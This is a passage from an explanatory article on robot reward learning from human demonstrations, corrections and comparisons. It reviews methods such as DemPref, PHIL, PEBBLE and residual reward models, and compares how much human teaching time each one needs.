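This makes the pushed path more probable under the formula above. Suppose the robot gives laptop distance a weight of 0.2 and uprightness a weight of 1, so it takes the direct path. The person pushes it onto the detour, which raises laptop distance by 0.7 and lowers uprightness by 0.3. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.55 and 0.85. The detour now scores 1.04 and the direct path 0.91, so one push has changed the robot's choice.

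The push also taught the robot to give less weight to keeping the mug upright, which the person may not have intended. In earlier work, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues reduced this kind of unintended learning by letting each push change the weight of only one feature. That helps when the tilt was an accident, but it slows teaching when the person meant to correct two things at once.

### DemPref: demonstrate first, then compare

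Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, put the "demonstrate, then compare" order into practice in a method called DemPref. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, developed it further. The software starts by treating all sets of weights as equally likely, then updates this belief after the demonstrations:

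belief in weights w ∝ exp(β × total reward of the demonstrations under w)

This leaves out the hard-to-compute sum over all the other trajectories the person could have produced. The software then chooses two trajectories, asks the person which is better, updates its belief and repeats. The 2019 version chose questions by volume removal, and the 2021 version added the information-gain questions described earlier and the rule for when to stop asking.

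Bıyık and colleagues trusted demonstrations much less than comparisons. They usually set β to 0.02 for a demonstration, while their formula for comparisons amounts to a β of 1. Even so, in simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the robot as much about the weights as roughly 20 comparisons alone on a reaching task, 30 on a driving task and 35 on a spacecraft landing task.

More demonstrations did not always help. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, starting with three gave worse results than starting with one. The extra demonstrations had made the software more confident in the wrong weights, and the comparisons then had to correct this.

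Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as an option in later questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the highest-ranked of the three carries over to the next question, so every question contains at least one reasonable option. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor, which makes it attractive for novices, although ranking three trajectories takes more effort than choosing between two.

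### Fifteen people and a keyboard

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. Each taught a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while keeping its gripper low and avoiding a block. With DemPref, participants gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. With inverse reinforcement learning, they gave five demonstrations, from which software inferred the reward. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that the two methods learned about equally well from a simulated teacher. They then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward, and participants watched the results on the real robot with the block in a new place.

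Participants gave the demonstrations by keyboard, and many struggled even after time to practise. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot." Robots trained only on these demonstrations often didn't head for the goal, because the software had put too much weight on avoiding the block. Significantly more participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref for a similar task.

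Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, however. The software took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or 11 minutes for all 15, and several people complained about the wait. One also found the purpose of the questions hard to understand. This version used volume removal, so the later information-gain questions might have been easier.

The study is good evidence that comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations, but weaker evidence against teaching by demonstration in general. It used five keyboard demonstrations, and five hand-guided ones might have done much better, since Vanc and colleagues' participants found guiding an arm by hand easier than remote control. The study also measured success by its participants' own ratings, and compared its approach with a method that infers a reward rather than with behaviour cloning.

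### Mehta and Losey's unified method

DemPref needs a list of features in advance. Mehta and Losey replace the list with a neural network that learns to score each situation, and train it on the idea that whatever the person did was better than something similar they could have done. For each demonstration, software makes slightly distorted copies by adding smooth random bends to the path. The network then learns from three kinds of comparison:

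- The demonstration should score higher than its distorted copies.
- A corrected stretch should score higher than the stretch it replaced, and higher than distorted copies of itself.
- A trajectory the person ranked higher should score higher than one they ranked lower.

The method applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each comparison and adds up the losses, weighting each kind of input equally. It trains three such networks side by side. When the robot asks for a comparison, it chooses two trajectories that each network scores confidently but on which the networks disagree.

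Mehta and Losey then use an optimisation program to compute the robot's highest-scoring path from the start to the goal. They avoid trial and error, which they consider slow and possibly unsafe with a person beside the arm. Their method suits carrying a mug, where the software can calculate how moving the joints will move the gripper, but it would suit folding a towel much less well because the software would also have to predict how the cloth moves.

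In a test with simulated teachers, the robot learned to carry coffee low over a table or around a laptop. It received six inputs each time, either all of one kind or split evenly between two or three kinds. A mix of two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons gave better results than any set with fewer kinds. Part of the benefit may come from timing rather than variety, and Mehta and Losey suggest this for some of the differences. The robot updated its reward after each correction, so the next correction addressed a new mistake, whereas all the demonstrations came before it had learned anything.

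For their user study, they recruited 15 people on a university campus, with an average age of 25. Five taught a seven-jointed arm to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the person, and five to scoop with a cup and then pour. Everyone taught their task with four methods, giving six inputs for each:

| Method | Inputs | How the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Unified method | Two demonstrations, two corrections, two comparisons | Learns a reward, then computes the best path |
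| Human-gated behaviour cloning | Six demonstrations | Copies the person's actions |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Six demonstrations | Learns a reward from the demonstrations, then practises |
| A method developed for Atari games | Two demonstrations, four comparisons | Copies the demonstrations, then learns a reward from the comparisons and practises |

The researchers measured how much less reward the robot's final path earned than the ideal path. On all three tasks, the unified method did significantly better than both methods that practise. It did significantly better than behaviour cloning only on the task of keeping a distance from the person. Participants thought it learned better than all three alternatives, but they were not significantly more willing to use it again than behaviour cloning.

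With five people per task, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of mixed input over cloning. Six demonstrations are also very few for cloning, so the study doesn't show that mixed input would still do better with fifty. The methods differed in both their algorithms and their mix of inputs, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. Waiting time may also have affected the ratings, because teaching took about 10 minutes with the unified method or cloning and more than 15 with the others.

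### Turning takeovers into comparisons

Software can treat a takeover, like a push, as a comparison between what the person did and what the robot was about to do. HG-DAgger uses only the person's actions. PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, also uses what the robot was about to do.

The teacher wears a headset that draws the robot's planned movement in the air in front of the gripper. Each plan covers the next 1.5 seconds, and the policy makes a new one every half second. When a plan looks wrong, the teacher holds down a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller. The policy keeps proposing plans during the takeover, but the robot doesn't follow them. Software pairs each rejected plan with the robot's actual movement over the same 1.5 seconds. When a new plan looks acceptable, the teacher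 releases the trigger, and the software doesn't count that plan as rejected.

PHIL trains the policy directly on these pairs, without a reward model:

loss for a pair = −log σ(β × (imitation loss on the rejected plan − imitation loss on the corrected movement))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β here sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between the two imitation losses. Suppose β is 10 and the policy currently reproduces its own plan better than the correction, with an imitation loss of 0.3 for the plan and 0.5 for the correction. The pair's loss is 2.13. If training reverses the two numbers, it falls to 0.13. The policy also keeps training on the original demonstrations so that it doesn't forget them.

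Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger on a real arm that had to pick up a banana, fold a towel, put a lemon in a drawer, and cook a carrot by putting a pot on the stove, moving the carrot into it and closing the lid. Each method learned from five attempts during which the teacher could take over. Averaged over tasks and numbers of demonstrations, the success rate rose from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3% with PHIL for a diffusion policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a pretrained VLA.

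That comparison changes two things at once, since the HG-DAgger teacher had no preview and took over later. Jiang and colleagues also tested the combinations separately, using the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations. "Early" takeovers used the preview and "late" ones did not. The mixed set had two early and three late attempts. Each success rate comes from 25 runs.

| Training and takeovers | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
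|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| HG-DAgger, early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger, mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| PHIL, late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| PHIL, early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| PHIL, mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Learning from the rejected plans helped only when all the takeovers were early. With late takeovers, it did slightly worse than plain copying. With a mixture of early and late ones, it failed almost completely, although plain copying of the same mixture did nearly as well as PHIL at its best. A likely reason is that a late takeover begins with backing out of a mistake, which is good to copy in that situation but a poor example of what to prefer in general. This matters because householders will sometimes react late, however good the preview is.

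*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* also draws comparisons from the period before the takeover. It assumes people step in after the robot's behaviour has been getting worse, so each moment in that period should score higher than the next. After the takeover, each point on the corrected path should score higher than the matching point on the path the robot had planned.

The researchers tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a real arm as it picked up and placed objects. Comparisons from after the takeover were better for working out where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that combined the two did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections it had not trained on. But the researchers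 did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether a robot would act better as a result.

The assumption that the robot's behaviour steadily worsens before a takeover also fits some takeovers better than others. With PHIL's preview, a teacher who sees what the robot is about to do may step in while it is still doing well. Software that assumed a decline would then learn to avoid good behaviour.

### Letting the robot choose what to ask for

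If every input is evidence about one reward, a robot can in principle choose which kind of input to request. It would estimate how much information each kind should provide, subtract a penalty for the burden on the teacher, and request the kind with the highest result. The figures below are made up and use a penalty of half a bit per minute of the teacher's time.

| Situation | Ask for a demonstration | Ask for a comparison |
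|---|---|---|
| Skilled teacher, nothing learned yet | 2.0 bits − 1.0 (2 minutes) = 1.0 | 0.5 bits − 0.1 (12 seconds) = 0.4 |
| Skilled teacher, after one demonstration | 0.4 bits − 1.0 = −0.6 | 0.45 bits − 0.1 = 0.35 |
| Teacher who struggles with the controls, nothing learned yet | 0.8 bits − 3.0 (6 minutes) = −2.2 | 0.5 bits − 0.1 = 0.4 |

The robot would ask the skilled teacher for one demonstration and then switch to comparisons, but would start the struggling teacher on comparisons.

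Bıyık and colleagues use this kind of rule only to choose among comparisons and decide when to stop. Extending it to demonstrations is harder, because the software would have to predict what a particular person would produce with a particular interface. They proved that collecting demonstrations first provides at least as much information as collecting them last, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the software can choose better questions once it has received one.

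In the simulations, the advantage of this order was consistent but small. The simulated teacher gave the best demonstration available, and the proof assumes that the software has the right model of how people demonstrate. The simulations and the proof therefore provide little evidence about how well this order works for a novice whose first demonstration is misleading.

Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks the room layouts that together reveal the most about the reward, then picks the inputs within them that rule out the most remaining possibilities. In two simulated grid worlds, this method lost almost no reward in new layouts and did better than choosing inputs at random. However, the algorithm is designed for a teacher who already knows the true reward, so a robot could not use it as it stands.

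### When the teacher is wrong in the same way every time

The rationality coefficient allows for random mistakes, which cancel out as inputs accumulate, but not for mistakes that always go in the same direction. Mehta and Losey describe a person who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. More demonstrations would only raise the probability the software assigns to the person wanting the object in the middle.

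People's own behaviour can also differ from what they want of a robot. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more cautiously than they do themselves. Combining inputs helps here because someone who drives aggressively can still pick the gentler of two clips. But the software must identify which input is more reliable. If it gives both equal weight, the demonstrations will pull the reward towards aggressive driving. Mehta and Losey suggest that software could learn which of a person's inputs are biased, but they leave this to future work.

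The software must also assume which options the person had. Someone who steers by keyboard may produce a path with sharp corners because the keys allow nothing smoother. Software that assumes a smooth curve was possible will infer that the person likes corners.

### When the reward leaves something out

A robot can learn from human input only what its reward function can express. Mehta and Losey compared their neural network method with DemPref using 500 simulated teachers, who each gave one demonstration and then answered 10 comparisons. The teachers' preferences depended on three features. When DemPref's feature list included all three, it did better than the neural network. When one was missing, DemPref got worse with more answers because it fitted every answer using only the other two.

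The results for pushes were similar. Methods with a complete list of features did as well as the neural network or better, and those with an incomplete list mostly did worse. In a home, the list will usually be incomplete, because few engineers would think to include details such as a particular kitchen knife that rusts in the dishwasher.

A neural network doesn't need a list, but it can still learn the wrong reward if it is taught in only one environment. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited, perfect input there can leave the reward ambiguous. If the laptop always sits in front of the same person, nothing the teacher does can separate "keep away from the laptop" from "keep away from the person", and the teacher can't see which one the robot has learned until someone moves the laptop.

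### More ways to teach, more to learn

Participants in Mehta and Losey's study did not rate the unified method as significantly easier than the others, nor did they report liking the variety of inputs significantly more. Supporters of mixed input expect people to welcome a choice of inputs, but the study didn't test whether people benefit from choosing for themselves, because the researchers fixed the mix at two of each kind.

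Each kind of input also brings its own demands. DemPref's participants had to learn the keyboard controls and then wait for questions. A PHIL teacher has to read a three-dimensional plan through a headset, judge it within a second or so and steer with a hand controller. A novice given all of these options might not practise any of them enough to become good at it.

Some kinds of input are useful only once the robot has learned part of the task. When Mehta and Losey's participants taught by behaviour cloning, they could correct just part of the robot's movement, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from doing the task that they chose to demonstrate all of it again.

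## How much teaching each approach needs

Mehta and Losey's participants chose to demonstrate the whole task again, which fits a common claim that showing teaches a robot more per input than judging does. Bıyık similarly argues that comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, but that each conveys so little that a robot may need far more of them, which is also impractical for ordinary users.

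### Bits and joint angles

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. A 100-step demonstration on a seven-jointed arm records 700 joint angles. If software stores each angle as one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits, the demonstration fills 5,600 bits. By this count, one demonstration contains as much information as 5,600 comparisons.

That figure is much too high because the numbers are correlated. A joint's angle at step 51 is nearly the same as at step 50. If ten points along the path are enough to reconstruct the rest, only 560 bits remain. Many of those bits describe things the teacher doesn't care about, such as which of several equally good routes the mug took or how much the teacher's hand shook.

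The robot may also need very little information. Picking one set of reward weights out of a million takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. With perfect questions and a teacher who never errs, 20 comparisons would be enough. If the teacher answers wrongly 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits and the minimum rises to 38 comparisons. The one-bit limit on each comparison therefore sets a minimum for any algorithm, but it doesn't show that a robot needs thousands of comparisons or that a demonstration supplies the relevant information.

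A more realistic estimate comes from Bıyık and colleagues' simulations of DemPref, which suggest that the first demonstration is worth roughly 10 to 25 comparisons. A novice's demonstration would probably be worth less than the simulated teacher's.

The robots in those simulations had a short list of features to weigh. Without such a list, a neural network has to learn the reward from the robot's raw situations and actions, which can require a very large number of comparisons.

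### Why PEBBLE needs thousands of comparisons

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) aims to reduce the number of comparisons that RLHF requires by adding two things to the method of Christiano and colleagues.

The first is a period of exploration, before anyone answers a question, in which the robot earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already been in. The first clips people judge then show varied behaviour instead of flailing, so their first answers teach the robot more.

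The second is relabelling. PEBBLE stores every step the robot takes and trains on the stored steps repeatedly. Whenever new answers change the reward model, the software recalculates the predicted reward for every stored step. If the model learns in the third session that passing over the laptop is bad, every earlier carry over the laptop becomes a useful example of what to avoid.

PEBBLE used 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons on four simulated tasks with a robot arm. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that it needed 25,000 to learn to open a drawer and that some tasks took up to 50,000. A simulated teacher made all of these comparisons. When Lee and colleagues judged one-second clips themselves, they made 50 to 200 comparisons in at most an hour.

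Nobody could reasonably make 25,000 comparisons. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study averaged about four seconds per comparison. At that rate, 700 comparisons take 47 minutes, 25,000 take 28 hours, and 50,000 take 56 hours.

Robot arms need more comparisons than walking robots partly because their tasks come in stages. Hejna and Sadigh point out that a person can't judge where a robot should move a block until it has learned to grasp one. Early answers about grasping give no information about where to move the block, and the robot may take a long time to reach that stage.

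### Starting from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of comparisons by training the reward model on other tasks first. Opening a window, a drawer or a door involves reaching for a handle and then moving it, so a model that has learned to score the first two shouldn't have to learn to score the third from scratch.

They used a technique called MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that predict the answers well on the earlier tasks. MAML looks for weights that will predict well after a little more training:

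minimise the sum over earlier tasks of L(ψ − α × gradient of L on that task's comparisons)

Here ψ is the starting weights of the reward model, L is the usual comparison loss and α is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets is the model after one training step on a task. MAML therefore scores starting weights by how good the model becomes after training on some answers.

On a new task, the cycle runs as follows:

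1. The robot practises, using the pretrained model's scores as its reward.
2. Every few thousand steps, software picks pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and the teacher answers a batch of questions.
3. Software resets the reward model to its pretrained weights, then adapts it to all the answers so far.

The reset matters because the model adapts quickly when it starts from the pretrained weights. A version without the reset generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

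Hejna and Sadigh tested this on six simulated arm tasks that the model had not seen. They allowed 200 comparisons each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, about a twentieth as many as PEBBLE had used. The robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of comparisons. On three tasks, halving the number made little difference.

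These savings depended on a great deal of earlier teaching. The pretraining covered 25 variations of each of 10 tasks, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. At four seconds each, a person would need almost 1,700 hours to answer them. Instead, a program answered them using the known reward for each simulated task. It also answered the questions about the six new tasks.

### The same method with people answering

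Because the method needed so few comparisons, Hejna and Sadigh could also test it with real people. One person, who already knew the method and the tasks, trained simulated robots on four tasks: moving a point (36 comparisons), reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm (48), and closing a window (64) and a door (100) with a robot arm. Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the reaching task. The trials show that the method can work with human answers, but not that it would work with answers from non-experts.

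The questions turned out to be hard for people to answer, because choosing clips on which the reward models disagree often produces pairs that look identical to them, such as two movements that differ slightly in one joint. Bıyık and colleagues had found the same weakness in volume removal. A simulated teacher doesn't have this problem, because it can compare two reward totals however close they are.

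Hejna and Sadigh changed the procedure to let people skip questions, draw more of the pairs from random sampling, and give the robot longer to practise between sessions. Skipped questions still counted towards the total.

Pretraining reduced the number of questions needed and made them easier to answer. Near the end of the window task, PEBBLE showed the person two arm positions that were hard to tell apart, while the pretrained method showed a closed window and an open one. The pretrained reward had led the robot to the window sooner, so its clips differed visibly. On the two robot-arm tasks, the person skipped fewer questions with the pretrained method, and their answers matched the true reward more often.

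PEBBLE never learned to close the window from human answers. It made some progress on closing the door, probably because slamming the arm into a door is enough to close it. The pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, which Hejna and Sadigh suspect hurt its performance. Earlier tasks can teach a robot habits that a new task doesn't need.

The four people differed in how often their answers matched the true reward of the reaching task. The robot performed well when agreement was about 75% or higher, and worse when it was lower. With only 48 answers, a few mistakes make a large difference.

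Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method on a real Franka Panda arm, using policies trained only in simulation, with up to 200 comparisons for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block. They describe the pretraining answers as artificial, and a program apparently answered the later questions too, since they don't list these tasks among their human trials. In reaching, the arm stopped about 6 cm from the goal on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. In pushing, the block ended up 19 cm from one goal and 6 cm from the other, compared with 28 and 17 cm for PEBBLE. The new method's average errors were still larger than the 2.5 cm and 5 cm that Hejna and Sadigh counted as success.

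### Using what nobody has judged

A reward model can also learn from the robot's own practice. A teacher judges only a few clips, while the robot records every step. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) introduces REED, a method that uses these recordings to train part of the reward model to predict the next situation from the current situation and action. The model can then learn that two different movements both tip the mug before anyone has judged either. A simple final layer learns from the teacher's comparisons which outcomes people prefer.

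The scores below come from three simulated tasks in which a program answered in place of a person. A score of 1 means the robot earned as much reward, averaged over training, as one trained on the true reward. For REED, the table gives the better of its two versions.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 comparisons | REED, 50 comparisons | PEBBLE, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
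| Walking on four legs | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues say that REED matches with 50 comparisons what earlier methods achieved with 500. Compared with PEBBLE, this is clearly true only for the four-legged robot, though the improvement at 50 comparisons is large on all three tasks. The gains were much smaller on a robot arm. With 2,500 comparisons, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.49 for pressing a button and from 0.15 to 0.21 for sweeping an object into a hole. One of REED's two versions failed on both tasks.

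A third way to save comparisons is to give the robot a rough reward to start from. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, split the reward into two parts:

reward = prior reward + learned correction

For the mug, the prior might be the remaining distance to the coaster, so the correction would have to learn only that the mug should avoid the laptop. Cao and colleagues tried priors that they wrote by hand, priors that the language model GPT-5 wrote from a task description, and priors that software inferred from demonstrations.

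Adding a learned correction to the prior reward worked much better than retraining the prior. On a button-pressing task, the success rate was 20% when comparisons adjusted the weights of a prior inferred from demonstrations, but 100% when the prior stayed fixed and comparisons trained a separate correction. The method also succeeded with a prior that rewarded the opposite of the right behaviour. The correction takes the prior's value as an input, so it can learn to treat low values as good.

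Cao and colleagues then cut the number of simulated answers from 50 per session to 5, which reduced the total during training from 5,000 to 500. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while robots with a handwritten or GPT-5 prior still succeeded at least 85% of the time.

In another test, a program gave wrong answers on purpose. With 10% of answers wrong, a robot trained with MRN, another method that learns from comparisons, pressed the button only 16% of the time. Adding a handwritten prior raised this to 99%. With 15% wrong, the robot succeeded 2% of the time without the prior and 46% with it. The number of answers that is enough with a perfect simulated teacher may therefore be far too small with a person who occasionally misjudges a clip, unless the robot has another source of information.

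Five volunteers then gave 400 answers on a window-opening task, and the robot with a prior learned faster and more reliably than one trained with PEBBLE. However, the screen showed the volunteers each clip's true total reward as a hint. People teaching a robot at home wouldn't have that number, because if it were available, the robot could learn from it without asking them.

### Hours of judging and hours of showing

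The number of inputs is a poor measure of effort when the inputs take such different amounts of time, even if all of them are comparisons. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked people to compare whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

Their average of four seconds per answer comes from clips of one or two seconds. A person often needs a longer clip to see whether a gripper has a firm hold on a mug. At 12 seconds per answer, which is realistic for five-second clips, 25,000 answers take 83 hours. Hejna and Sadigh's expert took between 22 minutes and an hour per task while training four policies at once, or 9 to 11 seconds per question, including time spent waiting for the robot.

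Human answers can also be less useful than a program's. In the worst of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, they were only half as useful. At that rate, a task that needs 1,000 comparisons from a program would need 2,000 from a person.

According to Bıyık, engineers typically collect hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, usually by remote control, before a vision-language-action model performs a new task reliably. Zou and colleagues used 100 per task for RoboPrompt in 2026. In Vanc and colleagues' study, each joystick demonstration took 26 to 65 seconds. At that rate, 100 demonstrations would take between 43 minutes and 1 hour 48 minutes, not counting failed attempts or time spent putting objects back.

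| Teaching | Inputs for one task | Human time | Who gave the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 comparisons | 47 minutes | Mostly contractors |
| PEBBLE, opening a drawer | 25,000 comparisons | 28 hours | A program |
| Hejna and Sadigh, opening a drawer | 1,000 comparisons | 67 minutes | A program |
| Hejna and Sadigh, closing a door | 100 comparisons | 7 minutes | One expert |
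| REED, walking | 50 comparisons | 3 minutes | A program |
| Cao and colleagues, opening a window | 400 comparisons | 27 minutes | Five volunteers |
| RoboPrompt's starting policy | 100 demonstrations | 43 to 108 minutes | A person using a hand controller |

The comparison times assume four seconds per comparison, and the demonstration times are based on Vanc and colleagues' joystick times. All of them are estimates rather than the time a teacher actually spent.

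Without pretraining, showing is far more efficient than judging. In the 28 hours that teaching the drawer task with PEBBLE would take, someone with a joystick could record between 1,500 and 3,800 demonstrations. With a pretrained reward model, judging needs ten times as many inputs as RoboPrompt's starting policy but about the same amount of time. Showing still teaches more per input, but it does not necessarily take less of a person's time.

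This comparison favours judging because, in most of the experiments with judging, the robot received exact positions in a simulator, whereas RoboPrompt's robot had to work from camera images in the real world. But the times assume that every demonstration is usable, which favours showing. With judging, the robot also still has to practise after 1,000 comparisons, and this can take hours.

Christiano and colleagues argued in 2017 that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon stop mattering. For an Atari game, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and five hours of judging at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Their reasoning makes sense for a company that can hire contractors, but five hours of watching clips is too long for a householder who wants a robot to open a drawer.

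### Ten thousand inputs of every kind

These figures come from different tasks and robots. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) instead compared six kinds of input, given in equal numbers. They used ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks.

Every input came from a program. For each environment, Metz and colleagues recorded 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from policies at various stages of training, then generated the inputs as follows:

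- **Ratings.** The program sorted the segments' total rewards into ten equal ranges and gave each segment a score from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons.** It preferred the segment with the higher total and left out pairs that were too close.
- **Corrections.** An expert policy started from the same situation as the original segment, and the program kept its attempt if it did better.
- **Demonstrations.** These were the same expert attempts, without the originals.
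- **Descriptions.** The program grouped similar situations and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster its average reward, as if a person had said "moments like these are worth this much".
- **Comparisons of descriptions.** It stated which of two clusters was better.

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of input, then used each model to train a policy. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best policies. Demonstrations gave the best policy on the swimming robot, and comparisons had no general advantage. On some robots, including the swimmer, most policies performed well below one trained on the true reward.

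Demonstrations did not win easily, even though each contains many numbers. Metz and colleagues trained the reward model to score each demonstration above a segment of random behaviour, so the loss function treated a whole demonstration as the winning side of one comparison. It made no direct use of most of what the demonstration revealed about individual actions.

Behaviour cloning does use the individual actions, and Metz and colleagues included it as a baseline. They trained a small network to copy about 500,000 recorded pairs of situation and action. A householder would never supply so many, so even this baseline tests copying with plentiful data. Equal numbers of comparisons and corrections also don't take equal effort. 10,000 comparisons take 11 hours at four seconds each, while 10,000 corrections take 28 hours at an optimistic ten seconds each.

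The noise tests are more relevant to human teachers. Metz and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the underlying rewards before generating the inputs. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded situations and actions instead. They measured how closely each learned reward tracked the true one. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those learned from descriptions held up well. Rewards learned from demonstrations started out less accurate but changed less.

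A less accurate reward model did not always produce a worse policy. On the simulated humanoid, policies trained from demonstrations performed nearly as well as the expert, although their reward model correlated poorly with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise stopped the model from relying too much on tiny differences between segments.

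When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of inputs, comparisons did relatively well, while ratings and descriptions lost more performance. This may be partly because they derived the rating scale and the clusters from the full dataset, so a small sample of the resulting feedback differs from what a program or person would have produced from little data.

The main limitation is that the noise was random, unlike many human mistakes. The results for descriptions are even harder to apply to people, because there is no obvious way to tell a robot that a certain combination of joint angles and movements is worth 0.3. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such input would be difficult.

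### What pretraining leaves for the teacher

In both approaches, much of the teaching now happens outside the home, during pretraining. Bıyık describes how Octo, a general robot policy, learned from hundreds of thousands of demonstrations before engineers adapted it to particular robots and tasks. Householders don't have to repeat that work, but a new task can still take a hundred demonstrations or more, as the 2026 figure for RoboPrompt shows.

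Pretraining does more to reduce how much teaching a robot needs afterwards. In Kwon and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a person could correct how a robot picked up and placed objects with a single sentence only because the pretrained model could already pick things up.

Pretrained reward models do a similar job for judging. ReWiND, a method from Bıyık's group, learns to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed from a video and a written instruction. Its training examples need no human judgments:

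- In an ordinary demonstration, progress rises steadily. In a video of six frames, the third has a progress of 3/6.
- In a rewound demonstration, it rises and then falls. If the video runs forwards for four frames and then back for two, progress goes from 1/6 to 4/6 and back down to 2/6. A robot that reaches for a cup and backs away looks much like one that has dropped it.
- When the instruction belongs to a different video, progress is 0 throughout.

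The model learns from a few demonstrations of each of several tasks in the robot's surroundings and from recordings in a large public collection. None of these demonstrations has to show the task the robot will learn later. The instructions are also reworded automatically to help the model understand different users.

ReWiND then scores the existing demonstrations, and software trains a first policy on those scores. For a new task, the person supplies only a sentence. The robot attempts the task, the reward model scores each attempt, and the policy improves. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice made the pretrained policies five times as good. This is better evidence of fast learning than of readiness for use, because five times a low success rate can still be low.

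In 2026, a robot arm using Liang and colleagues' Robometer improved at a task without any human comparisons. Five years earlier, PEBBLE had used 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a simulated drawer.

Pretraining works best when the new task resembles the pretraining tasks. For a very different task, Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than an adapted pretrained one. Householders can't easily tell how similar their task is, because they have never seen the pretraining data.

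When people judge real robots, they now often make only hundreds of comparisons, partly because the robots also learn from demonstrations. In most of Torne and colleagues' 2026 tasks, the robot had already learned from demonstrations before people began judging it, so they could judge, for instance, how well it served toast rather than whether it had found the bread.

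## What non-experts can supply, and at what effort

A few hundred comparisons are a small burden only if people find them easy and answer them well. Few studies have had the same people both judge a robot's behavior and show it what to do, and even fewer have then tested what the robot learned.

### Three ways to teach a robot to catch bugs

Suay (2016) did both, with 31 people aged 18 to 35. Eleven had no background in robotics, 14 called themselves novices and six called themselves experts. Each taught a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to clear moving toy bugs off a table. The robot could pick up a bug directly in front of it with a magnet, sweep a bug towards that spot with a brush, or wait. Suay had programmed these three movements in advance, so people only had to teach the robot when to use each one. They had ten minutes with each of three methods, in varying order:

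- With live scores, the robot tried an action and the person rewarded or punished it on a screen. The person could also narrow down the robot's next choice.
- With hand guidance, the person moved the robot's arms through the task, and software turned the movements into a plan in which each step had its own conditions.
- With labelling, the robot asked the person to choose the right action when its confidence was low, and the person could also correct a choice it had just made.

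Suay then checked how often each final policy chose the right action. On average, labelling gave the most accurate picking up and sweeping, followed by live scores. Nobody managed to teach sweeping by hand guidance, which did best on waiting only because a robot that has learned nothing stands still. A robot that never moved would have been right for 77% of the positions a bug could be in.

Judging did badly here, with no policy trained on live scores right in more than about 22% of positions. People mostly praised right actions and criticised wrong ones, as the method required, but they had too little time. The software divided the camera image into 100 cells and learned about each one separately, which makes 300 combinations of cell and action. Sweeping took about five seconds, and at that pace a robot can try only 120 actions in ten minutes. Many people saw no improvement before the session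 ended, and some stopped giving scores or changed how they gave them. A program that generalised from one cell to its neighbours would presumably have learned more from the same scores.

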